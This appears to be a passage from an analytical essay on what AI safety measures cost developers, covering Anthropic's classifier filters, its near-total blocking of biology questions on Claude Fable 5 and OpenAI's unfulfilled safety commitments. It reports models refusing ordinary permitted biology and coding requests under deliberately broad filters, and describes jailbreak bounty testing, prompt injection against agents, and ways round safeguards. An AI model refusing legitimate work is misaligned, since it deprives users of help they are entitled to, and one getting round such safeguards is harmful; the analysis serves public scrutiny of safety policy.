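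To reduce the computation needed, they had a small classifier screen all traffic and pass about a tenth of it to a better one. The small classifier could be less accurate because a false alarm now led to a check by the better classifier instead of a refusal. They then replaced the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the main model already computes as it writes. In their worked example, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many. In the final system, the probe passes on about 5.5% of traffic.

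| System | Computing (previous generation = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million attack attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, better one for suspicious cases | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, classifier for suspicious cases | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

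Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, written for a general audience, reports that the final system adds about 1% to computing, down from 23.7%, and that its 0.05% refusal rate is 87% lower than the original's. The saving in computing is real and very large, but the 87% figure overstates the latest improvement in refusals, because the previous generation had already reduced the rate to 0.073%. The last round of research cut refusals by about a third, and two of the intermediate designs had slightly lower refusal rates than the final one.

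The evidence for stronger protection is also weaker than the evidence for lower cost. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, made about 198,000 attempts, and found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak. At the older system's rate, the same number of attempts would have exposed about four weaknesses. But a system no better than the old one would still have had about a one in nine chance of showing one or none. Bounty hunters can also miss universal jailbreaks, as they did in the version with two separate classifiers in sequence. Experts working outside the bounty found one in that version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

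### The rates applied to a busy service

A hypothetical service that handles 10 million requests a day, at one cent of computing each, would spend $100,000 a day. On that service, the chemical-weapons version of the 2025 system would refuse 38,000 harmless requests a day and add $23,700 a day to the computing bill, or about $8.7 million a year. The 2026 system would refuse at most 5,000 a day and add about $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. The prototype would have refused 4.4 million requests a day.

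Almost all the requests that such a filter refuses are harmless. If 100 of the 10 million requests came from people trying to build a weapon and each system caught 95 of them, the 2025 system would refuse 400 harmless requests for every dangerous one, and the 2026 system about 53.

Some users get more of these mistaken refusals than others. Somebody who uses Claude to write marketing copy will probably never trigger the filter. But suppose that working biologists and chemists send 50,000 of the 10 million requests and get all 5,000 mistaken refusals. The overall rate is still 0.05%, but one in ten of these scientists' requests is wrongly refused. Sharma and colleagues had already noticed that their classifiers increased refusals more for chemistry questions than for ordinary traffic.

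### Biologists and Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic widened the filters sharply when it released Claude Fable 5, a general-use version of a model class previously restricted to selected partners. When a safeguard triggered, an older, weaker model answered instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happened in under 5% of sessions on average. That figure counts sessions and includes cybersecurity, so it is not directly comparable with the 0.05% of requests in the classifier research, but it suggests a much broader filter.

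In August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that it had deliberately launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. Its tests indicated that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help that was not available elsewhere. The company also argued that good and bad uses are hard to separate in biology. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on a toxic component of snake venom. A precise filter was not ready, and waiting for one would have delayed the general release by weeks or months.

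Anthropic therefore used the broad filter instead of delaying the release. If a new model brought in $50 million a week, 5% of it from life scientists, an eight-week delay would cost $400 million. Losing every life scientist as a customer would cost $20 million over the same eight weeks, or $130 million over a year. On these invented figures, the company chose by far the cheaper safeguard, though releasing the model with no biology filter would have cost even less.

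The restrictions affected paying customers, because only subscribers could use the model, according to The News International's *Why Anthropic’s Mythos-class Claude Fable 5 refuses to answer basic biology questions* (2026). Anthropic had also promoted Fable 5 for drug discovery, which made the restrictions look stranger. The trade publication pharmaphorum, in *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*, reported an immediate backlash from AI researchers. By August the blocking had become a running joke, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model*, which quoted one observer as saying that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made".

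An anonymous biologist made the most detailed complaint in *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post on Cremieux's blog. The biologist wrote that safeguards as broad as those at launch would block questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework, and that a history of interest in biology alone might lead to blanket refusals. They also objected that Anthropic publishes the results of its biological risk tests but not the tests themselves, so outsiders cannot judge whether the danger justifies the restrictions. They examined one of the company's public biology benchmarks and found several apparent errors, including a question about a "human organ" that used mouse data.

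Mechanize, a company that builds training material for AI developers, sponsored the post, and the biologist quoted its essays approvingly. But Anthropic's account supports the complaint about everyday questions, because the questions it later allowed were largely of that kind. The complaint about secrecy is harder to resolve, because publishing detailed tests of how well a model helps with dangerous biology could itself be dangerous. Without those tests, though, customers have to trust the company's claim that it needed to refuse their requests.

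Anthropic's staff narrowed the filter by rewriting its rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulting experts inside and outside the company, and retraining the classifier. In the company's tests, this cut the number of biology questions sent to a weaker model by about 85%. The change mostly helped patients, students and clinicians. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

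Those customers were missing valuable help with protein design. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Claude Mythos 5.1, the September version with looser safeguards, designed proteins that attached to their intended targets nearly 50% of the time, compared with a typical rate of 10% to 15%. The publicly available version, Fable 5.1, still passed life-science research to older models.

In October, Dario Amodei listed the biology safeguards among decisions that had cost Anthropic business, Constantin (2026) reported in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*. He wrote that biologists joke about how strict the safeguards are and that competitors sometimes use them as a selling point against the company. Amodei was answering a critic and had a reason to stress the sacrifice. The jokes are easy to confirm, but the claim about competitors rests on his word,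 and neither shows how much business Anthropic lost. Even Anthropic might struggle to calculate that, because a US export-control directive led it to withdraw Fable 5 soon after the launch, and the withdrawal must also have driven customers away.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in biology. Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026) reported in September that the company had its own laboratory. Drug companies could reasonably worry about a supplier that does drug research while limiting what customers can do with its best model. There is no evidence that the commercial interest affected the filters, and the programme to give outside scientists access makes that less likely.

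The benefit is as hard to measure as the cost. Amodei said that Anthropic had seen and blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons. But a legitimate scientist and a weapon-maker could ask many of the same questions, as Tom's Guide pointed out in *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, so the company cannot know how many of the requests it blocked would have led to harm.

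### Exemptions for vetted scientists

A developer can reduce the burden on legitimate users, without loosening the filter for everyone else, by checking who its users are. Anthropic did this on a small scale from the start of ASL-3. Its staff manually vetted some customers for legitimacy, compliance with company policies and information security, then exempted those it approved from the classifiers' restrictions.

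In 2026 Anthropic turned this into a Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government. Approved professionals can use Mythos with biology safeguards designed for research, while all its other safeguards stay in place. The first participants had joined by September, three months after Fable 5's launch, but at that point only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. By November Anthropic had expanded the programme and was inviting applications from organisations doing biomedical research, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes a similar scheme for security professionals, with three levels of access.

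Vetting probably recovers much of the revenue that the filter lost from large drug companies, which are used to paperwork and can wait for approval. It is likely to do less for students, independent researchers and small foreign laboratories. Staff have to review every application, and vetting creates a new risk because an approved account is worth stealing and an approved employee may have bad intentions.

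### Filters at rival companies

OpenAI has a similar system for biology. Cunningham and colleagues describe a fast classifier that detects whether a conversation concerns biology, followed by a second check that needs more computing when it does. Anthropic's first stage detects signs of an attempt to get around the safeguards, so more ordinary biology conversations can skip the second stage. Both designs save computing by running the second classifier on only a small share of traffic.

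OpenAI has had the same problem with customers. It acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims, and it offers selected institutions a less restricted service. A biologist who switches from Anthropic's models to OpenAI's may still need special permission. This limits how many customers Anthropic loses to its closest rival, so its caution costs it less than it would if Anthropic were the only one with such safeguards.

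Other models were far more permissive. In *RefusalBench*, Brkic, Weidener and Jovanovic tested 19 frontier models in May 2026 on 141 biology research prompts. The prompts came in sets of three with the same framing but increasing risk, from harmless to borderline to dual-use (useful for both good and harmful purposes). Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Three models did not refuse a separate set of prompts that the researchers thought every model should refuse.

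The benchmark measures refusals whatever their cause, so it cannot distinguish developers that run separate classifiers from those that train the main model to refuse. Its results show that a frustrated biologist had other options a month before Fable 5 came out, which makes Amodei's remark about competitors more believable. A weapon-maker had the same options, so Anthropic's filter can protect the public only to the extent that its models are better at dangerous biology than the most permissive alternative.

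### Whether a cheaper filter still counts

Anthropic's researchers made the filter fit within a smaller safety budget. Suppose a developer has $2 billion in annual revenue, about what Claude was bringing in when Opus 4 launched, and spends $1 billion of it on the computing that serves its customers. If filtering all of that traffic added 23.7% to the computing bill, it would cost $237 million, or nearly 12% of revenue, and most leaders would argue over it. If it added 1%, it would cost $10 million, or 0.5% of revenue, which few leaders would discuss at length.

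Anthropic never bore the full higher cost, because in May 2025 it applied the new protections only to its most capable model, and the version it deployed may have been more efficient than the one in the January research. Still, its leaders accepted the filters before the biggest savings were available. Their decision should be judged by the cost they expected at the time, which was noticeable but probably not painful. Keeping the same filters in 2026 costs much less and would be a small concession if it were a new request.

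The research required more cooperation than an isolated safety team could expect. About 40 people signed the 2025 paper. The probe in the 2026 system reads the main model's internal calculations, so engineers had to connect it to the software that serves the model. Neel Nanda said this kind of change meets more resistance than a text filter. Cunningham and colleagues credited 14 people with work on this infrastructure. Jared Kaplan, who had publicly defended the ASL-3 decision when he was responsible scaling officer, was one of two senior staff who gave the project high-level guidance. The researchers had support from senior staff, and there is no sign that they had to overcome a refusal.

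Lower computing costs also make it easier for Anthropic to use filters on more models and for other companies to copy them, but they don't make the filters less likely to refuse a drug company's toxicology questions. Better classifiers can stop blocking questions about blood tests. However accurate they are, somebody still has to decide whether to refuse a request that would help both a vaccine researcher and an attacker, and the safeguard's main cost now comes from that decision.

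Anthropic decided to refuse nearly all biology requests at Fable 5's launch and most professional biology requests afterwards. That decision is better evidence of a large safety budget than the classifiers' computing bill, but weaker evidence of internal advocacy. Amodei has defended the policy as a company choice, and Anthropic has not disclosed who proposed it or whether anyone objected. The safety staff's demonstrable contribution was mostly to reduce what the filters cost.

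## What OpenAI withheld and what it refused, 2023 to early 2026

Anthropic's safety staff mostly worked for leaders who already agreed with them. Disagreement is easier to find at OpenAI, where some safety researchers resigned and complained publicly about what the company had denied them. Between 2023 and early 2026, OpenAI failed to deliver at least two expensive safety measures. It also restricted, delayed or shelved several products, at least partly for safety reasons.

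### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways to control AI systems smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, a longtime researcher, led it. The company publicly promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years.

Sam Altman, the chief executive, had argued for an in-house team that spring, according to a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *OpenAI #16*. The reporters put the potential value of the promised computing power at more than $1 billion. Leike told them the team had been "a pretty effective retention tool".

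Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team, which then had about 25 other members. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said it had never received close to 20%. Researchers could ask for extra chips between OpenAI's quarterly reviews of computing budgets, but senior managers routinely turned down Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, helped make the decisions.

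Four people told the New Yorker that the team actually got 1% to 2% of the company's computing power, and a researcher said most of it was on the oldest machines with the worst chips. The researchers believed OpenAI was saving better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. When Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

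The promise was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023, the promise could have meant 20 units every year, 5 units a year for four years, or one or two units a year at first and most of the 20 in the fourth year. Under the last reading, a team with 1% to 2% was roughly on schedule, but OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months, long before the fourth year.

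Superalignment had a co-founder in charge and a public commitment, but its actual share of compute fell between two pessimistic estimates of what insiders would get without any promise. Buck Shlegeris imagined 3% for the ten isolated employees in his scenario, and Rohin Shah guessed 0.3%.

Company politics may partly explain the chip shortage. Sutskever, a board member, voted to fire Altman in November 2023. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever never came back to work. Kahn's sources said he was the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments about chips. Five of them said the shortage worsened after he left, but another said it had existed from the start.

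A change of strategy may also have contributed. After Leike resigned, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that they wanted to focus on testing models under development, and the company moved the team's researchers into its wider research division. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, was open to this arrangement but thought critics had good reason to be sceptical. The new strategy could explain why OpenAI closed the team, but it does not explain the refusals of the previous ten months.

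The refusals probably led some staff to leave OpenAI. By August 2024, eight more of its safety researchers had left, including Jeff Wu, who had helped build GPT-2, and co-founder John Schulman (Fortune, 2024). They may have left for many reasons, but Leike complained when he left that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" (computing power).

### The watermark

In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had a working tool for identifying text written by ChatGPT but had not released it. According to a summary in The Decoder (2024), staff had been discussing the project for about two years, and the tool had been ready for about one.

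The tool relies on a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the text. A language model gives each possible next token a probability and then picks one partly at random. The watermark replaces the random part with numbers that only the holder of a secret key can reproduce. In a version that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson devised while working at OpenAI, the key produces a number *rᵢ* between 0 and 1 for each candidate token *i*, which has probability *pᵢ*. The model then picks the token with the largest value of

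*rᵢ*^(1/*pᵢ*).

Each token still comes up about as often as it should, so readers notice nothing. But the chosen tokens have unusually high values of *r*, and someone with the key can detect this in a long enough passage.

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has built a text watermarking method to detect ChatGPT-written content* reported that the tool was 99.9% effective, according to OpenAI's internal documents. That might have been good enough by the standard the company set in 2019 for detecting GPT-2's text.

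In a worldwide survey that OpenAI commissioned in April 2023, supporters of a detection tool outnumbered opponents four to one, according to a Journal passage quoted by Willison (2024). But when OpenAI surveyed ChatGPT's users, almost 30% said they would use it less if it had a watermark, The Hans India reported. Most of the benefit would have gone to the public, while OpenAI would have lost customers, including some who were paying for text they could pass off as their own.

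If 30% of users had cut their use by a tenth, OpenAI would have lost 3% of its traffic. If half of that 30% had left, it would have lost 15%. The lower figure is more plausible because people often threaten to leave a service and then stay, but even a 3% loss would have been noticeable for a company competing for users.

OpenAI also said it hesitated because anyone could remove the watermark by having another model reword the text, and because the tool might stigmatise non-native English speakers who use AI. The first objection is strong if the aim is to stop professional propagandists, but weaker if it is to catch students who paste in an essay unchanged. OpenAI did not reject every imperfect safeguard, since it later adopted biology filters that skilled attackers could also sometimes beat. It may have withheld the watermark because the benefit was doubtful and the commercial loss was obvious.

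### Voice Engine

OpenAI was more cautious with Voice Engine, a model that can imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording. It first developed the model in late 2022. In September 2023 it used Voice Engine to give ChatGPT a spoken voice but limited the model to that purpose, later citing the new risks. It also showed senior policymakers an early version so they would understand what the technology could do.

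OpenAI announced Voice Engine on 29 March 2024 but gave access to only a small group of partners. In the announcement, quoted in FlowingData (2024), the company attributed its caution to "the potential for synthetic voice misuse". It said it would use the small tests and public discussion to decide whether and how to offer the model widely.

OpenAI gave up sales of custom voice cloning, the riskiest use of its Voice Engine model, although other companies already offered cloning. It kept earning money from the model's main commercial use, which was providing preset voices for ChatGPT and its text-to-speech service.

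No account names an employee who asked for the restriction, and OpenAI had legal reasons to be careful. Slator's *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual Generative Voice Engine* pointed out that the US Federal Communications Commission had banned AI-generated voices in automated phone calls the month before. Two months after the restriction, the actress Scarlett Johansson accused OpenAI of giving ChatGPT a voice that resembled hers after she had declined to take part. OpenAI said it had hired a different actress. The dispute gave the company another reason to keep the restriction.

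### How OpenAI decides that a model is dangerous

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it reached the decision on Voice Engine. For the most dangerous capabilities, though, it has a written procedure, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The second version, dated 15 April 2025, covers severe harm from biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

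Each subject has two capability classes, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives people with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating known threats than the tools available in 2021. It is Critical if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process of engineering a threat on its own. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it must have them even during development, and it must stop developing the model until it has worked out what those safeguards should be.

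Staff start with automated tests on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses dangerous requests. They decide in advance which scores would suggest that the model has reached a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff from across the company, considers the results but is not bound by them. It can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper research, such as trials with human experts.

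If the model is rated High, staff write a second report on how someone could cause severe harm with it, how well the planned safeguards work and how much risk remains. The group then recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further or strengthening them. The chief executive, or someone he appoints, makes the final decision. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* quotes a similar division of powers from the first version of the policy.

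The advisory group has little formal power. OpenAI's leaders appoint its members and chair, and can make decisions without it. In the framework's words, the group has no ability to "filibuster". It is also supposed to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". Anthropic's responsible scaling officer has more formal authority, because he or she decides jointly with the chief executive.

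OpenAI's rule also puts less of the burden of proof on those who want to release a model than Anthropic's did in May 2025. The advisory group may conclude that a model scoring below the preset levels is not High, and can use its judgement in unclear cases. OpenAI can also lower its requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided it announces the change, stays more protective than the rival and judges that overall risk will not rise meaningfully.

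### ChatGPT Agent

In July 2025, OpenAI was about to launch ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web, run code and carry out tasks for a user. As a precaution, the advisory group recommended treating it as High in biology and chemistry, and the leaders agreed. ChatGPT Agent was the first OpenAI product in that class, according to Fortune (2025).

OpenAI acknowledged in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no definitive proof that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. The agent did no better than earlier models on a set of 350 virology questions. But it correctly answered four of ten very hard questions that depended on searching the scientific literature, whereas the earlier model o3 had averaged 1.5. OpenAI reasoned that its previous models were already close to the threshold, and that a series of small improvements could carry a model across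 it even if no single step looked important. This reasoning avoids the weakness in GPT-2's staged release, where OpenAI had compared each version mainly with the one before.

The classification required OpenAI to run its two-stage biology filter on all of the agent's traffic. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the second stage, a reasoning model, caught 83.8% of the dangerous items (recall), and 64.7% of the items it flagged were dangerous (precision). OpenAI wrote that it had chosen to catch more dangerous material even though this would sometimes block safe uses.

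Before the launch, the UK AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks, which OpenAI then patched. Sixteen outside red-teamers with relevant doctorates made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded the company's internal risk limits and 25 were complaints that the model had been too cautious. In another test, people without a biology background took quizzes about making two biological agents, with and without help from a version of the product that had early safeguards. With its help, their average score rose from 44.7% to 50.5% on one quiz and fell from 37.8% to 36.9% on the other. OpenAI concluded that the product had no large effect, though the test could have missed a smaller one.

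OpenAI also made the product less useful to limit prompt injection, in which instructions hidden on a web page hijack an agent. It turned off ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and restricted which files the agent could download when running code. On sensitive sites, such as a bank's, the agent stopped if the user looked away. None of this seems to have delayed the launch, which came while several companies were racing to sell agents.

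This is the clearest success for OpenAI's internal safety staff in these years, because an internal group recommended a step that would annoy some customers and the leaders accepted it without definitive evidence. It isn't known whether anyone had to be persuaded. Anthropic had activated similar protections for Claude Opus 4 two months earlier, so OpenAI risked less than if it had gone first. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on biological as well as nuclear dangers, praised the precautionary classification.

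The decision also committed OpenAI beyond a single product. OpenAI soon gave GPT-5's reasoning model the same classification. By August 2026 it was treating the new GPT-5.6 models in ChatGPT, including the default for free users, as High in both biology and cybersecurity.

### The delayed open-weight model

Filters on OpenAI's servers cannot protect an "open-weight" model, which people can download. On 31 March 2025 Altman announced that the company would publish its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, according to ActuIA. In June he postponed the release, which Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for 'Something Amazing'* attributed to an unexpected research result. On 11 July, a week before the new date, he postponed it again, this time for safety tests.

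Altman said OpenAI needed to review "high-risk areas" and did not know how long this would take. In the same statement, quoted in BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*, he explained that once the weights were out, "they can't be pulled back". Aidan Clark, who led the research, gave the same reason, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). OpenAI published the model, gpt-oss, on 5 August, about three weeks later than planned.

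The delay probably lost OpenAI little revenue, because the model was free. But OpenAI missed a release date for the second time in two months and began competing slightly later with the companies that already offered open models. It had similarly delayed GPT-2, another model it was going to give away.

Nobody has reported who asked for the extra tests. Under the Preparedness Framework, releasing a model's weights can call for a new assessment, and testers should consider what an attacker could do by fine-tuning the model. Safety staff could therefore have cited the framework, but the leaders may not have needed reminding. The model might also have been unready for other reasons, as it had been in June. But Altman could have cited another technical problem instead, and the safety explanation fits because released weights can't be recalled.

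### Adult mode

In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotic conversations for adults. OpenAI planned to launch this "adult mode" in December, then moved it to the first quarter of 2026. In early March it delayed the feature again to focus on more important work, according to Android Authority. On 25 March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved it indefinitely, and the company confirmed this the next day, according to *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026).

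Several groups had objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which drew on the Financial Times report. Some employees doubted that the feature served OpenAI's mission. Members of an OpenAI advisory board warned that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot, and one feared it might become a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI was already facing at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths.

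The feature also didn't work properly. When engineers trained models on sexual material, the models sometimes described illegal acts, and these outputs were hard to filter out. OpenAI planned to keep children out by estimating each user's age, but its system misclassified about 10% of people in internal tests. If 10 million teenagers used ChatGPT and the system mistook 10% of them for adults, a million would have access to explicit conversations.

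Investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". The Next Web thought this might have been the decisive objection. TechSpot added two more reasons for caution: Elon Musk's company xAI had recently got into trouble over sexualised images made by its chatbot Grok, and OpenAI was dropping what it called "side quests" to focus on business customers. OpenAI closed its video app, Sora, the same week.

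Staff and advisers probably helped to end the project, but it seems unlikely that they were essential. The product had a faulty age check, unhappy investors and little expected profit, so it would have struggled even if every employee had liked it. OpenAI said it would study the effects of sexual chats and emotional attachment before deciding. In September 2026, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the feature still had no launch date.

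### Does the size of the cost predict the answer?

| Measure | What OpenAI stood to lose | Other pressures on the decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of computing power for Superalignment | Chips worth perhaps $1 billion or more | Competing demand for chips, a boardroom conflict | Promised but not delivered |
| Text watermark | Some use by almost 30% of customers | Doubts about how well it would work | Not shipped by August 2024 |
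| Limits on Voice Engine | Sales of custom voice cloning | New rules on automated calls | Adopted |
| High class for ChatGPT Agent | Blocked biology requests, computing for filters | Similar protections at Anthropic | Adopted |
| Open-weight delay | About three weeks on a free model | Possible technical problems | Adopted |
| Shelving adult mode | Revenue that investors expected to be small | Lawsuits, investors, technical faults | Adopted |

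The two measures that failed were probably the most expensive, so cost roughly predicts the outcome. This supports the claim that insiders win only what a developer can easily afford. But there are only six publicised cases, most of the costs are guesses, and the failures differ from the successes in other ways.

The failed measures would have taken away something OpenAI already had. Superalignment needed chips that other teams wanted, and the watermark risked driving away existing users. The successful measures mostly limited new products, so they reduced future gains. Managers tend to defend their current budgets and customers harder than revenue they don't have yet.

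Launches also give safety staff an opportunity that they lack at other times, because somebody has to approve a release and an unresolved objection can delay it. By contrast, OpenAI's leaders could refuse the watermark and the chips simply by leaving things as they were. They never had to announce that they had rejected the watermark, and each quarter they could give Superalignment a small budget without formally withdrawing the promise.

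ChatGPT Agent is the main reason to doubt that the size of the burden alone determines whether OpenAI adopts a safeguard. Filtering one new product was a modest burden, but OpenAI later accepted High safeguards for models that it offered to all ChatGPT users. The total burden may now exceed what the watermark would have imposed. However, OpenAI approved it one model at a time, whereas Superalignment had asked for a billion dollars' worth of chips in a single promise.

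Employees' leverage also seems to have weakened. In OpenAI's early years, executives discussed a plan to make national governments compete to fund the company, and dropped it after several employees talked about quitting. A former employee named Hedley told the New Yorker that Altman had always given more weight to the prospect of losing staff than to the danger of a war between great powers. In 2024 the leaders of Superalignment did quit, and OpenAI dissolved their team. By then the company was much larger, and most of its staff had shown during the boardroom conflict that they would follow Altman, so a few resignations from the safety team were a weaker threat.

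## Claude Mythos restricted to selected partners, February to June 2026

The safeguards that OpenAI accepted mostly limited new, usually minor products. In spring 2026 Anthropic, by contrast, restricted its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was so good at breaking into computers. For about two months after announcing the model, the company let only selected organisations use it. In June it gave everyone access to Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards.

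### From a wedding in Bali to Project Glasswing

In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini tested how much damage he could do with Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had just made available for internal review. Carlini is a well-known researcher whom the company pays to find out whether hackers could use its models for espionage, theft or sabotage. The model's abilities staggered him, according to the opening of a Bloomberg investigation reproduced in OODA Loop's *How Anthropic Learned Mythos Was Too Dangerous for the Wild*. Logan Graham, who heads Anthropic's 15-member Frontier Red Team, told Bloomberg, "Within hours of getting the model, we knew it was different," as quoted in Tangermann's *Top Security Experts Alarmed by Power of Anthropic’s New Hacker AI*.

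On 7 April, Anthropic announced the model and a programme for using it defensively (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They were to find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers got hold of a comparable model.

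Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. But it wanted to sell models of the same class once it could detect and block their most dangerous output, and it planned to try new safeguards on a weaker Opus model first.

Schappert (2026) reported in *Mythos access by Discord group reveals real danger of AI-powered hacking* that members of a Discord group had gained access to the model by 24 April, despite the restriction.

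### How large the jump in hacking ability was

A hacker has to find a weakness in a program and then build an exploit, which uses the weakness to make the program do something its owner forbids. Few people are skilled at both, so many weaknesses remain for years. Anthropic feared that a model with these skills would make attacks much cheaper and more frequent.

Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in the widely used video software FFmpeg. Automated tools had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without detecting the flaw. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, the software on most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine. It did nearly all of this without human guidance. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier, 2026) reported that the model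 turned flaws in Firefox into 181 working attacks, compared with two for Anthropic's previous flagship model. *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (80,000 Hours, 2026) reported that Carlini said he had found more bugs in a couple of weeks with Mythos than in the rest of his life.

The British government's AI Security Institute also reported a significant advance on simulated multi-step attacks in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview later became the first model to complete the attacks on both of the institute's simulated networks, although it succeeded on the harder one in only three of ten attempts.

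The most careful public review is *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (11 June 2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI. It combined about fifteen tests, mostly of how well models build exploits, into an index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. On that trend, a model this good at exploits would have been expected around November.

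Some sceptics had pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well as Mythos Preview on several tests. Epoch AI traced part of the disagreement to an early internal version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5 but much weaker than the version Glasswing partners received. Several of the tests were also too easy to distinguish the two models. On the combined index, GPT-5.5 was only two to three months ahead of the trend.

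The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws entered in public records exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Glasswing also brought much more money for searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program whose maintainers had already used several AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's practical advantage in searching was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious. These improvements are still useful because people have to check every report.

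### The safeguards on Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, which was modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to users who already had access to the preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company prepared the public version. In the month before launch, it moved staff from various teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards. They trained the model to decline dangerous requests, analysed patterns of misuse after the fact, and ran classifiers like the biology ones, which passed blocked requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8.

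The classifiers blocked plainly harmful requests, such as one for a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as a search for vulnerabilities that might be for defence. Anthropic also added what it calls a safety margin by blocking some requests it knew were probably harmless, so that an attacker who slipped slightly past the classifiers would reach only harmless material. It made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model and expected this to frustrate users. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it wanted to make the model generally available safely "as soon as we could" and would refine the filters afterwards.

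More than 1,000 hours of red-teaming and bug-bounty work had found no universal jailbreak, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic also began keeping users' data for 30 days because new ways around the safeguards might still appear.

Amazon researchers soon got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code demonstrating an exploit. On 12 June the US government learned of their report and banned foreign nationals from using either new model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. It then found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99%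 of the time but also flagged harmless coding work more often. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

### What the restriction cost

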